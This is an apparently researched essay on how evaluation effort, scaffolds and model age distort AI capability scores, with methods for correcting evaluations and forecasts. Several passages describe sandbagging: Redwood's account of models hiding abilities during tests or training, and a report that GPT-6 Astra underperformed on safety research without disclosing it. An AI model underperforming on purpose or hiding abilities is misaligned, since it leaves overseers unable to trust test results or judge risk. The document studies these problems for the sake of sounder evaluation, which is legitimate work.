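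| All, tested a year before publication | 12,649 | 3.83 |
| Only papers that state a test date | 746 | 3.52 |
| Leaving out papers that mention "ChatGPT" without a version | 10,009 | 7.49 |
| Treating such mentions as the best model ChatGPT offered at the time | 12,685 | 2.21 |

The first three rows use the stated date where there is one. Researchers who report their test date may be unrepresentative because they may also choose models more carefully. Alternatively, the assumed 180-day delay may be too short for the other papers. Applying the 180-day rule to the 746 papers with known dates would help to tell these explanations apart. If their median were also near 10 under that rule, the assumed delay would be the more likely cause of the difference.

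Gringras and Salahshoor counted any mention of "ChatGPT" without a version as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which also enlarges the gap. They did this for the main model in 1,897 papers. The full text identified the model in 189 of these papers, and it was better than GPT-3.5 Turbo in 119 of them and never worse.

The size of the gap is therefore quite uncertain. We learn little from the median being above zero, since almost no paper can test a model better than the best public one. The gap's growth is more informative, and it was between 1.8 and 6.0 points a year under every assumed delay.

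*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) also found a growing delay between the release of the newest model a study named and the study's publication. The average delay rose from about 4 months in early 2023 to 18 months in mid-2026. The paper measured the models' age and not their ability, so it supports the trend but can't confirm the 10.45 points.

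Randomised trials usually provide the strongest medical evidence, but they tested much older models than other studies did. The median model in these trials was 21 months old at publication, compared with 3 months in preprints. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this gap more to the choice of model than to the length of trials, because trials of model families still receiving updates showed no extra delay. This evidence is weak because only 22 trials were in that group, and a slow trial that began with a current model could easily be counted among the trials of discontinued families by the time it was published.

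### What changed when researchers repeated the tests

A conclusion based on a weak or old model can still be true, because a better model might fail too. Gringras and Salahshoor did not re-run any of the studies, but they checked whether papers with negative conclusions had tested models that were further behind than those in papers with positive conclusions, as one might expect if weak models caused many of the reported failures. They found no significant difference.

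*Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) compared 22 OpenAI models up to GPT-5.2 on the same test. Each model read 45 descriptions that real people had written of their symptoms, and recommended emergency care, an ordinary appointment or self-care. It answered each case ten times with the same prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed with the physicians' answer 45% of the time and o1-mini 74%, but GPT-5.2 with reasoning agreed only 52% of the time. In all but one of its 217 errors, GPT-5.2 recommended more urgent care than the physicians thought necessary. A study of o1-mini alone would have given too high an estimate of its successors' accuracy on this task.

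Kopka and colleagues raised the same models' accuracy by an average of 4 percentage points by taking the least urgent of each model's ten answers. With this rule, o4-mini-high got 77% of self-care cases right, up from 48%. The rule could be dangerous in an emergency, however, and only two of the 45 cases were emergencies. Every model got the same plain prompt, so the test doesn't show what GPT-5.2 could do with a better one.

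Exam results can also stay about the same from one model to the next. Wang, Qin and Wu (2026), in *Performance stability despite iteration*, repeated their own test of 600 questions from China's medical licensing exam with newer versions of DeepSeek and ChatGPT, and reported stable performance. The model mattered more in radiology, where *A systematic review and meta-analysis of GPT-based differential diagnostic accuracy* found that the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high for GPT-4 and its variants as for GPT-3.5. If GPT-3.5 were right in 40% of cases, the newer models would be right in about 55%.

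The most detailed replication is of a study in *Nature Medicine*, which reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of emergencies. That figure came from only four cases, each in 16 variants. The prompt required the chatbot to answer with one of four letters and not to ask questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the original study's 60 basic cases to six leading models, varying the wording of the case and the form of the answer.

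| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all 60 cases | Too little urgency, four emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, original instructions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The same models could therefore appear to miss 17% or 50% of these emergencies. In free text, they often advised the patient to see someone that day and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. The AI judges that marked the answers had to fit this advice to the four-letter scale and often chose "within 24–48 hours" instead of "emergency department now". But the models wrote a new answer for each format, so some of the difference may come from the advice itself.

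The fall from 51.6% to 16.7% does not show that the six models are better than ChatGPT Health. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, and they used only the basic version of each case. In the original data, ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in just one of those four basic versions.

They also corrected one of their own conclusions. In an earlier experiment with 17 new cases, models did 6.4 points better with patient-style messages and free-text answers, and the researchers concluded that natural conversation restores performance. But on the original study's cases, the same kind of change made results slightly worse. The effect on a single case can be extreme. For one asthma patient in the earlier experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the right letter in 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care all 25 times in free text.

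### The VERSIO-AI checklist

Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item reporting checklist. It covers the exact model, how and when the researchers used it, and why they chose that version. It also covers reasoning, tools, scaffold, prompts, the number of runs, any human comparison, and whether the conclusion matches the evidence.

Under their proposal, journals would reject a paper without review unless it gave the model's exact identifier, said whether its claim was about the best available AI or a particular kind of model, and stated whether reasoning was on, if the model has that mode. Including all three would usually take about two sentences. In the GPT-4o mini example, the doctor could then see that the study had tested a small model and that its result did not describe the best AI available.

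The three items would also have identified the model in the papers that said only "ChatGPT", but not supplied the missing test dates, which cause much of the uncertainty in the audit's main result. A companion document for the checklist uses a different rule, rejecting papers that omit the model version or the test date. Gringras and Salahshoor have not yet reconciled the two rules.

Reporting alone would not have revealed the problem with the emergency cases. The checklist would have recorded that the prompt required a letter, but researchers had to try other formats to learn that this mattered. Journals would also have to enforce the reporting rules. CONSORT-AI, an existing guideline for clinical trials, already requires trials to report the version of the AI system. Bin Tareaf and colleagues could identify the version from the PubMed records of only half the randomised trials that named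 a model, although the full papers may include it.

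## How evaluators can correct a score for effort

Evaluators can measure how much a score depends on effort and word their claims to match, though they cannot make the score independent of effort. They need to plan how to record effort before the first run, because they cannot correct for it later without a record.

### Recording the effort

The VERSIO-AI checklist covers the settings of the final test. To correct a score, an evaluator also needs to know how much work went into finding those settings. A team that publishes one prompt may have written only that one or picked it from a hundred. For each model, the evaluator should log:

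- staff time, including time spent repairing the scaffold
- every combination of settings the team tried, including those it dropped
- the number of attempts per task, and how the team combined them into a score
- the tokens allowed and the tokens used
- hints, such as the right file to search or the news that a solution exists
- feedback, such as whether the model learned that an answer was wrong

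METR advises evaluators who measure effort in money to count all costs, not just the cost of the model's tokens. For example, if a model runs experiments while improving a program, the total should include the cost of those experiments.

The log should also include failed ideas. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute report negative results as well as positive ones so that colleagues don't repeat the same work. Failed ideas also help readers judge a score, because if a team tried 40 changes and none helped, the score is probably closer to the model's limit than one that nobody tried to improve.

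The institute's protocol also calls for a pilot study, in which evaluators try a few tasks and read what the model did. This can reveal major faults, such as a tool that never starts, before they spoil the main results.

### Testing both models at low and high effort

The evaluator next runs the old and new models with both a low-effort and a high-effort recipe. With these four scores, the evaluator can separate the difference between the models from the effect of effort. In the high-effort runs, each model should get an equal search for good settings, such as five staff days and 30 trial settings, rather than identical settings.

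Each of the four scores also has its own error. Suppose each standard error is 2 points and the errors are independent. The new model's lead at one level of effort depends on two scores, so its standard error is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points. The difference between the two models' gains from effort depends on all four scores, so its standard error is √(4 × 2²), or 4 points. An extra gain of 15 points for the new model would be clear, but one of 5 could easily be chance. Using the same tasks for both models usually reduces the error, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers both models' scores.

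If the old model is no longer available, the evaluator can run the new model with the old recipe. Suppose the old model's published score was 40 at low effort, and the new model scores 50 at low effort and 80 at high effort. The new model then leads by 10 points at low effort. Its lead at high effort is unknown, but is at most 40 points, assuming extra effort would not have lowered the old model's score.

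### Raising the effort until the score flattens

"High effort" may still be too low. To check, the evaluator can keep doubling the budget until a doubling adds less than an amount chosen in advance, such as 1 point. The raw score is then a fair summary. If the money runs out first, the score is only a lower bound, and the evaluator should report it as one, for example as "at least 62% with 50 million tokens, and still rising by 4 points per doubling".

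A flat curve is evidence only about the kind of effort the evaluator varied. Extra tokens may stop helping because the scaffold handles long runs poorly, and a better scaffold could make the score rise again. Evaluators should therefore also track how the score changes with their own work, by recording the best score after one, two, five and ten days. If a second week of adjusting prompts adds nothing, a third probably won't either, though a new technique might.

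METR adds that evaluators should ideally tell the model its budget and how they will score its work. A model that knows it will get credit only for its last answer has a reason to check that answer before submitting it.

### Four ways to summarize a curve

METR's July 2026 review of capability metrics treats a score as a function of the resources used to achieve it. Let A(x) be the AI's score on a task when the evaluator uses an amount x, and H(x) a human's score with the same amount. The resource can be money, time or tokens, but comparing AI with humans requires a common unit, usually money. METR mostly avoids saying which metric is best, but the strengths and weaknesses it describes suggest a use for each of these four metrics.

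| Metric | What the evaluator reports | Question it suits | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed spending | A(x) at one chosen x | Which model is better on this budget? | Misses gains from spending beyond x |
| Score at the plateau | A(x) once further spending adds little | How much can known methods get from the model? | The curve may never flatten |
| Spending for a fixed score | The smallest x at which A(x) reaches the score | How fast is a known ability getting cheaper? | Some models never reach the score |
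| Spending at which humans overtake | The largest x at which A(x) is at least H(x) | Up to what budget is AI the better choice? | AI may win at every budget |

METR calls the last metric the expenditure horizon. On most current tasks, METR expects AI and human scores to cross as the budget grows, because AI tends to do better with little money and humans with a lot. If AI scores higher at every budget, an evaluator can still compare what AI and humans cost for the same score.

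The following invented scores show how two of the metrics work.

| Spending per task | Old model | New model | Skilled human |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 20 | 24 | 0 |
| $10 | 35 | 45 | 5 |
| $100 | 45 | 65 | 45 |
| $1,000 | 47 | 80 | 85 |

When spending is equal, the new model scores 4 points higher at $1, 10 at $10, 20 at $100 and 33 at $1,000. Because the lead depends on the budget, the evaluator has to say which budget a reported lead is for.

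The expenditure horizon does not require choosing a budget. The old model and the human tie at $100, so the old model's horizon is $100. The human overtakes the new model somewhere between $100 and $1,000. Let k be the fraction of the way between those amounts on a logarithmic scale, and assume that scores rise in a straight line on that scale. The two scores are equal when:

65 + 15k = 45 + 40k

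This gives k = 0.8, which corresponds to 10^2.8, or about $630. The horizon has therefore grown roughly sixfold.

That figure is sensitive to small changes in score because the two curves cross at a shallow angle. If the human had scored 80 instead of 85 at $1,000, the new model's horizon would be $1,000 instead of $630. METR warns that such estimates are unstable when the AI and human curves have similar slopes.

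Neither metric corrects for uneven tuning, which could make the whole old curve too low.

Percentage points can also be a poor unit when scores are close to 100%. METR notes that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%. It suggests counting "nines" instead, using the formula −log₁₀(1 − p) for a success rate p. A rise from 90% to 99% then counts as much as a rise from 99% to 99.9%, because each cuts failures tenfold.

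### Separating real gains from lucky ones

High effort usually means trying many settings and keeping the best, which makes the winning score too high on average. Suppose that all the settings are equally good and their measured scores differ only by noise, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the best setting will look better than the average by these amounts:

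| Settings tried | Expected false gain (points) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 |

This bias can make one of two identical models appear better than the other. If the evaluator tries 100 settings on the first and 10 on the second, the first will appear about 2 points better.

Real settings usually do differ in quality, so part of the winner's advantage is real. If the true differences have standard deviation τ, the noise has standard deviation σ, and both are normally distributed, then on average:

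real share of the winner's apparent gain = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If τ and σ are both 2 points, the best of ten settings would look about 4.4 points better than average but would really be about 2.2 points better.

Evaluators can avoid inflating a score by choosing the settings on one set of tasks and reporting the score on another. Suppose an evaluator splits 200 tasks at random into two sets of 100, and the default prompt scores 60% on both. The evaluator tries 30 new prompts on the first set, and the best scores 68%. On the second set, that prompt scores 64%. The evaluator should report a gain of 4 points, not 8, because the prompt came first on the first set partly by luck.

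If the evaluator then tries more prompts and tests those on the second set too, that set becomes part of the search and its scores will also be biased. Closely related tasks, such as two that involve the same software fault, should go into the same set, because a prompt adjusted on one may do unusually well on the other.

Splitting the tasks makes the reported score less precise. A score of 64% on 100 tasks has a standard error of about 5 points, compared with about 3.4 on 200. The evaluator can recover some precision by swapping the sets and averaging the two results. In the swapped run, the evaluator chooses a prompt on the second set and tests it on the first. The average estimates how well prompts found by the search perform on new tasks, even if each run chose a different prompt.

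Rerunning the best-scoring prompt on the same tasks takes less work than testing it on new tasks, but corrects the score less. It removes the effect of luck that varies from run to run, but not the advantage of a prompt that happens to fit those tasks.

### What repeated failures allow

When a model fails n independent attempts in a row, the usual upper limit on its success rate p is the value at which (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of such a run, equals 5%:

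p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 30 straight failures, the upper limit on the success rate is 9.5%. A model with that rate would have about a 63% chance of solving the task at least once in ten more attempts. An evaluator who wants to claim a rate below 1% needs about 300 straight failures.

This limit applies to one task. If the evaluator instead makes one attempt at each of 30 different tasks, the same calculation gives a limit on the average success rate across tasks of that kind. The model could still solve almost one in ten such tasks every time.

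The limit also applies only to the recipe the evaluator used. If a broken tool made all thirty runs fail, the formula would still give 9.5%.

### Whether a test can set an upper limit

Barnett and Thiergart argue that no test can set an upper limit on a model's abilities. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* proposes a narrower kind of limit, on what particular people could do with a model under fixed conditions. The developer hires a team at least as capable as the people it is worried about and measures what the team can do with the model. In Redwood's example, 100 full-time contractors stand in for lone terrorists. The contractors are probably more numerous and more skilled than the terrorists, so if the team can't get dangerous help from the model, the terrorists probably can't either.

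The limit stops being valid as methods improve, because some researchers outside the hired team will publish better scaffolds and training methods. Redwood therefore suggests repeating the test periodically, with the team using whatever has appeared since the last one. The developer must also be able to respond to a bad result by restricting the model, which it can do if the model runs only on its own servers but not if people have already downloaded it.

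A model might also hold back during a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Redwood considers further training on similar tasks the main remedy, but describes several ways it could fail. Suppose a developer trains a model on five dangerous tasks and tests it on five others. If the model holds back on only one of the test tasks, it might never do so during training, so the training would not correct it. Training on human examples can also miss the model's best methods, which may differ from a person's. On RE-Bench, a test of AI research work, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants did.

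Researchers can test an elicitation method by training a model to hide an ability and checking whether the method recovers it. Redwood sees three weaknesses in this test. A model that learned to hide an ability without anyone intending it might hide it differently. A model might also sandbag the test itself, such as by hiding an ability to interfere with its own training. And researchers can't build the test for an ability that no one has observed yet. Redwood doubted that the models of the time could sandbag selectively, but in November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had done worse on some safety research without saying so. More effort by researchers may not reveal this problem.

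Evaluators also face a more basic difficulty in establishing upper limits on what models can do. Suppose someone claims that today's best models could automate 95% of AI research tasks if a strong team worked on them for four years, using a tenth of the computing used in their original training. No existing test could refute this claim, though most people would probably reject it. Developers replace their models too quickly for anyone to spend four years on one, and the tasks people care about also change. The last language models to be worked on that extensively may have been the BERT family, which thousands of researchers adapted in the years after 2018.

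This doubt is compatible with Redwood's proposal. A hired team's failure is evidence that a similar or weaker group would fail now, but only weak evidence that a whole field would fail with the same model in four years. Evaluators can still use past gains to judge some predictions about those four years more likely than others. They could estimate a range of outcomes for ten or a hundred times the effort, and later check how often such estimates were right.

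Developers can allow for future gains by adding a safety margin to the measured score. METR intended its 2024 experiment with GPT-4 to inform the size of such margins. METR's own tools and reward model added 8 percentage points, while OpenAI's post-training added 25. Suppose a new model scores 30% on similar tasks and the developer considers 50% dangerous. Adding a margin of 8 points gives 38%, which is below the danger level, but adding 25 gives 55%, which is above it.

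The right margin depends on what people could do to the model before the next test. The smaller figure may be enough if customers can only write prompts and scaffolds, but the larger one is a safer starting point if anyone can download the model and train it further. Evaluators should not apply either figure to a different kind of task without new measurements.

### What the EU and the AI companies require

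The European Union's AI Act places special duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, who can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission was due to gain the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

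The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires elicitation that is at least "state-of-the-art" and minimizes the risks of underestimating a model's capabilities and of sandbagging. Signatories must at least match the elicitation skills of people who might misuse the model, much as Redwood proposes. They must also match the scaffolds and tools they expect ordinary users to have.

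The chapter also requires that testers get enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and enough engineering help to find software faults and refusals that lower scores. They must have access to the version of the model with the fewest safety restrictions. The Code gives no minimum number of attempts or tokens, but suggests at least 20 business days for most tests.

Twenty days may not be enough to match a serious attacker's effort. In its rules on protecting models from theft, the Code describes a group of about ten experienced professionals who work for several months with up to €1 million. A company that expects a similar group to misuse its model would need a much larger effort than a few people can make in 20 days.

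The chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, also requires companies to include a safety margin for possible under-elicitation when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. They must report to the EU's AI Office how they elicited the model and how its scores compare across test settings, and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. They must update the report if further training, new tools or more computing at the time of use materially changes what the model can do. The public may see only a summary of the report.

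OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It regards any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, according to a passage quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI plans to run automated tests more often, partly because it can now improve models without a major new training run. It also does not always wait for proof of a dangerous ability. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

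Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, is less specific about elicitation. Anthropic promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk and to publish a report on its models' risks, including capability test results, every three to six months. But the main text sets no standard for how hard testers should work to elicit a model's abilities. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. It does state one threshold, for new chemical and biological weapons, in terms of what a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates could do with the model.

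Companies differ widely in how much elicitation they report. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* compared eight developers and found no mention of elicitation from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba, though those companies may have done some without describing it. Google DeepMind reported details such as 10 to 50 attempts in its cybersecurity tests. OpenAI reported up to 12 attempts on some tests and said it had used custom post-training, scaffolds and prompts where relevant, but did not specify which techniques it used on which tests. Outsiders therefore can't tell which of those scores already reflect high effort and which might rise with more.

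## How forecasters can correct a trend for effort

A forecaster usually draws a line through past scores and extends it. If the effort behind those scores changed over the years, part of the slope comes from that change. Evaluators can rerun a test at several levels of effort, but forecasters often have only published scores, some of them for models that nobody can run any more.

### How a changing gap bends a trend

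Choose one high level of effort, and call the best model's score at that level the true score. The published score falls below it by the elicitation gap. Over T years:

published growth per year = true growth per year − (gap at the end − gap at the start) / T

Suppose the true score rises from 30 to 60 in two years, or 15 points a year.

| Elicitation gap | Published score at the start | Published score at the end | Published growth per year |
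|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 20 | 10 | 40 | 15 |
| Shrinks from 20 to 5 | 10 | 55 | 22.5 |
| Grows from 5 to 20 | 25 | 40 | 7.5 |

A constant gap leaves the trend line's slope correct but lowers the line, which makes dates wrong. If scores rise 15 points a year, a 20-point gap makes every threshold appear to arrive 16 months late.

A shrinking gap between the published and true scores exaggerates progress only temporarily. In the second row, extending the published line for two more years gives a score of 100. The true score would reach only 90 by then, and the published score can't exceed it. Growth in the published score therefore has to slow from 22.5 points a year to at most 17.5, even if the models keep improving at the same rate.

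If the gap in the second row had closed entirely in the second year, the published score would have risen by 15 points and then by 30, which a forecaster could easily mistake for faster progress in the models.

The gap between low-effort and high-effort results can widen or narrow as newer models come out. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, a fixed token budget understated newer models' abilities more than older models'. On SWE-bench Verified, the gap between plain and elaborate scaffolds seems to have shrunk.

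### First shown and first possible

Forecasters tracking trends in what AI can do often date a capability by its first published success. The first model with that capability may have come out earlier, as GPT-5.5 Pro's disproof of the unit distance conjecture suggests.

The date a capability was first possible depends on how much effort is allowed and which methods count. Suppose a model comes out in January but can solve a problem only in a scaffold that someone invents in June. January is the right date for measuring how fast models improve, because the model was already good enough then. But nobody could have used the ability before June, so June is the better date for predicting practical effects.

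Changes in the delay between when a task becomes possible and when someone first demonstrates it can also distort a trend. If three tasks became possible in January of 2023, 2024 and 2025, and people took 18, 12 and 6 months to demonstrate them, the first successes would appear in July 2024, January 2025 and July 2025. They would be six months apart instead of twelve, so progress would look twice as fast as it was.

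Re-testing older models narrows down when a capability became possible. Suppose a company releases a model every six months, and its July 2026 model is the first known to solve some task. A tester gives the older models the same scaffold, budget and number of attempts. The January 2026 model succeeds in 4 of 100 attempts, and the July 2025 model fails all 100. If a 4% success rate is enough to count, the task became possible with that level of effort between July 2025 and January 2026. The July 2025 limit is less certain, because a model that fails 100 times could still have a success rate of up to 3%.

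This only works while the older models are available. METR (2024) could measure the effect of GPT-4's post-training only because it had access to the earlier versions. Once a company retires a model that runs only on its own servers, outsiders can't try a new scaffold on it. If both older models in the example had been retired, the tester would know only that the task was possible by July 2026.

Saved transcripts help a little after a model is retired, since testers can mark the old answers again, but they don't show what the model would have done with better tools. Testers can still rerun models that people can download. For other models, they could run a large-budget test on hard tasks shortly before retirement and keep the results for later comparisons.

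### Separate forecasts for low and high effort

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, made one set of forecasts for weak elicitation and another for strong elicitation. They worked in two steps. They first fitted a straight line to the release dates and Elo ratings of the best models. These ratings came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. Pimpale and colleagues then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts a rating into a benchmark score:

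Elo = c × release date + d

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × Elo + b))

To choose a method, the researchers repeatedly used the earlier models in a set of 38 to predict the later ones' scores on six benchmarks. For the best models, the two-step method using Elo ratings had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from release dates. Replacing Elo with a summary of several benchmark scores lowered the error to 8.2 points, but Elo ratings were available for almost every leading model.

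For the low-effort forecast, the forecasters ran 17 models in one simple scaffold with a command line, Python and a file editor. Each run could use at most 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The high-effort forecast added the best results from public leaderboards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one.

| Benchmark | January 2026, low effort | January 2026, high effort | Target score | Target reached, low effort | Target reached, high effort |
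|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 54% | 87% | 90% | January 2028 | March 2026 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% | 90% | June 2027 | December 2026 |
| RE-Bench (AI research) | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.0, the expert level | December 2026 | No forecast |

On SWE-bench Verified, strong elicitation was therefore worth almost two years of progress, but the dates were very uncertain. The 95% interval for reaching a score of 90% with high effort ran from October 2025 to September 2027.

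The high-effort forecast for SWE-bench Verified in January 2026 was slightly too high, and the low-effort forecast was much too low. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 80.8%, about 6 points below the high-effort forecast. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, had already scored about 67% with only a command-line tool, 13 points above the low-effort forecast.

Pimpale and colleagues expected the gap between low-effort and high-effort scores to be 33 points by January 2026, slightly wider than the 29 points they saw for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For Opus 4, the gap between the bare command line and a standard programming scaffold was only about 6 points. Scores near the top of a scale leave less room for a gap, so it helps to compare the odds of success (successes divided by failures). Better elicitation multiplied these odds by about 3.3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 1.3 for Opus 4.

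Developers had probably trained the newer models to do much of the planning and checking that scaffolds used to provide. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts left out recent advances in test-time compute and might be too conservative. The low-effort forecast was too conservative, but the high-effort one was not.

Problems with the benchmark make this conclusion less certain. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that some tests are flawed and that solutions leaked into training data. A model that remembers a solution may not need an elaborate scaffold, so leaks could have raised the low-effort scores and narrowed their gap with the high-effort scores. If some tests reject correct solutions, they would hold down the best scores, which may be why the high-effort forecast was too high.

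To check the low-effort Cybench forecast fairly, forecasters would need to run newer models in the original scaffold with the same 50-message limit. The RE-Bench forecast is less reliable because it used METR's scores for eight models, and METR had not put much effort into eliciting those models' capabilities.

### Estimating the frontier from the upper edge of many scores

Forecasters can also look at the best of a large number of scores. Thousands of people have trained open models further, some much more skilfully than others. The best scores among models with a given amount of original training compute roughly indicate what good post-training can achieve with such a model.

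*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* applies this idea to about 5,000 existing models and more than 2,000 newly tested ones. For each of six benchmarks, the researchers drew a curve that 98% of models with similar training compute should score below. They did not use the highest score because unusual results were common, and a single one could have set the curve. At 10²⁴ training operations, the curve was at 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems and 42% on GPQA.

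They then tested whether a curve drawn from one period's models still held in the next. If it did, about 2% of the later models should be above it. Out of 500 new models, for example, that would be about 10, and finding 40 would suggest that the frontier had moved. On four of the six benchmarks, the share stayed within 2 percentage points of the expected value. In mathematics, too many new models were above the curve. These comparisons covered less than a year, but newly tested models released up to March 2026 gave similar results.

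For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated upper edge in mathematics rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest dates in the data. On MMLU-Pro, a test that relies more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. These gains can't all be attributed to post-training, because newer models of the same size may also have had more or better original training.

This method partly corrects for uneven post-training, but not for any weakness that all the tests share. If every model gets the same poor prompt or small token budget, the whole edge will be too low.

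Forecasters who use the highest score instead of a percentile also have to allow for luck, because the best result tends to rise as more people submit entries, even if the models don't improve.

A forecaster who picks the apparent best model for every question will overestimate what the models can do together, because the apparent best may just be the luckiest. Suppose 21 models each have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly. After ten attempts each, the luckiest will on average appear to succeed 79% of the time. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, ran 21 models ten times on each question in 16 benchmarks and found that this bias inflated accuracy by up to 8.7%.

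After correcting for luck, Fowler and colleagues still found that choosing the best model for each question would reduce errors by an average of 54% compared with the best single model. Allowing several attempts raised the figure to 82%. These averages give every benchmark equal weight, including those where few errors remained. Without the extra attempts, average accuracy rose from 82.4% to 88.8%, which cuts the average error rate by about 36%.

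Nobody could get all of this gain in practice. Choosing the best model for each question requires knowing in advance which one will do well, and the 82% also assumes a perfect and free judge of the answers. Most of the researchers work at Martian, which sells software for choosing between models. Forecasters can use the estimate as an upper limit on what better selection could add, but they should not assume users can already achieve it.

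### Whether unused capability is growing

In March 2023, Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that GPT-4 had a "capability overhang" (quoted in Willison, 2023). He argued that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew how much the model could do, and that people would find out over the following years.

By the time GPT-5 came out, AI safety researchers disagreed about whether this overhang was growing. Those who thought it was argued that companies were moving to the next model before anyone had studied the current one properly. People had kept finding new abilities in GPT-3 long after its release, and they will presumably know much more about using today's models three years from now. If so, a model may pass a dangerous threshold well before a test detects it.

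Others replied that the overhang had probably shrunk or stayed about the same since GPT-4, because companies now use far more reinforcement learning. When a program can check the answers, this training brings out much of what a model can do with the computing budget used in training. On this view, using vastly more computing on each task might produce results 6 to 12 months early, but few people would pay for it.

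They accepted that models might still be under-elicited on messier tasks, where success is hard to check. But they thought one could set a rough limit by assuming that, with better elicitation, models could do these tasks as well as the ones they were trained on. This precaution is useful, but it depends on judging which trained tasks are comparable. For example, it is unclear whether a model that can fix a software fault in an hour could run a small shop for a day with the right scaffold.

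Sceptics of a large overhang also asked for examples of useful tasks that current models fail but could do with better general scaffolding. In their experience, models often fail because they don't understand a difficult problem. The other side answered that a lack of examples proves little, because few people in 2022 could have listed the techniques that later worked.

One participant proposed a better test, which is to elicit the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months ago as carefully as possible and see whether they match today's. The closest evidence comes from the ARC-AGI-3 experiment, where GPT-5.5 matched the newer GPT-5.6 Sol only when GPT-5.5 had the better agent.

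The gap has shrunk in programming and grown in cybersecurity, so one estimate is unlikely to hold for all of AI. A forecaster should estimate the gap separately for each kind of task and effort. Sandbagging could also widen the gap again, perhaps gradually and without testers noticing.

### Tasks that few people have tried

When researchers have barely tried a task, a low score is weak evidence of what models can do. Pimpale and colleagues forecast a gap of only 11 points between low and high effort on Cybench, compared with 33 on SWE-bench Verified, and they thought this was because people had worked much less on Cybench. A small gap between published scores can therefore mean that nobody has made a serious attempt at high effort.

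Untried tasks can also create a false trend. Suppose people have seriously tried to get AI to do 60 of the 100 tasks in a job, and it can do 45 of them. Counting the untried tasks as failures gives 45%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 45% to 85%. If people try 20 more tasks the next year and the same models can do 15 of them, the measured figure rises to 60% even though the models haven't improved. The success rate on the remaining 20 may be lower, since people tend to start with the tasks that look most promising.

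Uneven effort may also help explain why AI can be excellent at one task and poor at another that people find easy. Morris, Altman and colleagues call this uneven performance jaggedness and propose a way to measure it in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026). For each task, they calculate how many standard deviations the model is above or below the average person, or the average expert. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of those results across tasks. A model that is equally far above people on every task scores zero.

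In the example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on visual puzzles, giving an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 and 0.47 standard deviations above average on the same tasks, giving an index of 0.91. The newer model was more even because it had improved more on the puzzles. With only two tasks, the example illustrates the method but provides little evidence about AI in general.

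Morris and colleagues suggest that post-training may increase jaggedness by pushing models towards specific goals, but they did not test this. They also describe jaggedness as a structural property of current model designs and of how developers scale them up. Both could be true. For example, companies earn a lot of money from programming tools and have put far more work into them than into getting a model to run a vending machine, but that task may also be harder for a model to learn.

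Researchers could separate these explanations by spending as much staff time and computing power on a neglected task as on a popular one. If the neglected task's score rises quickly, lack of effort was probably a large part of the reason it was low. Until someone does this, forecasters should expect sudden jumps on commercially valuable tasks that companies have only just started to work on.

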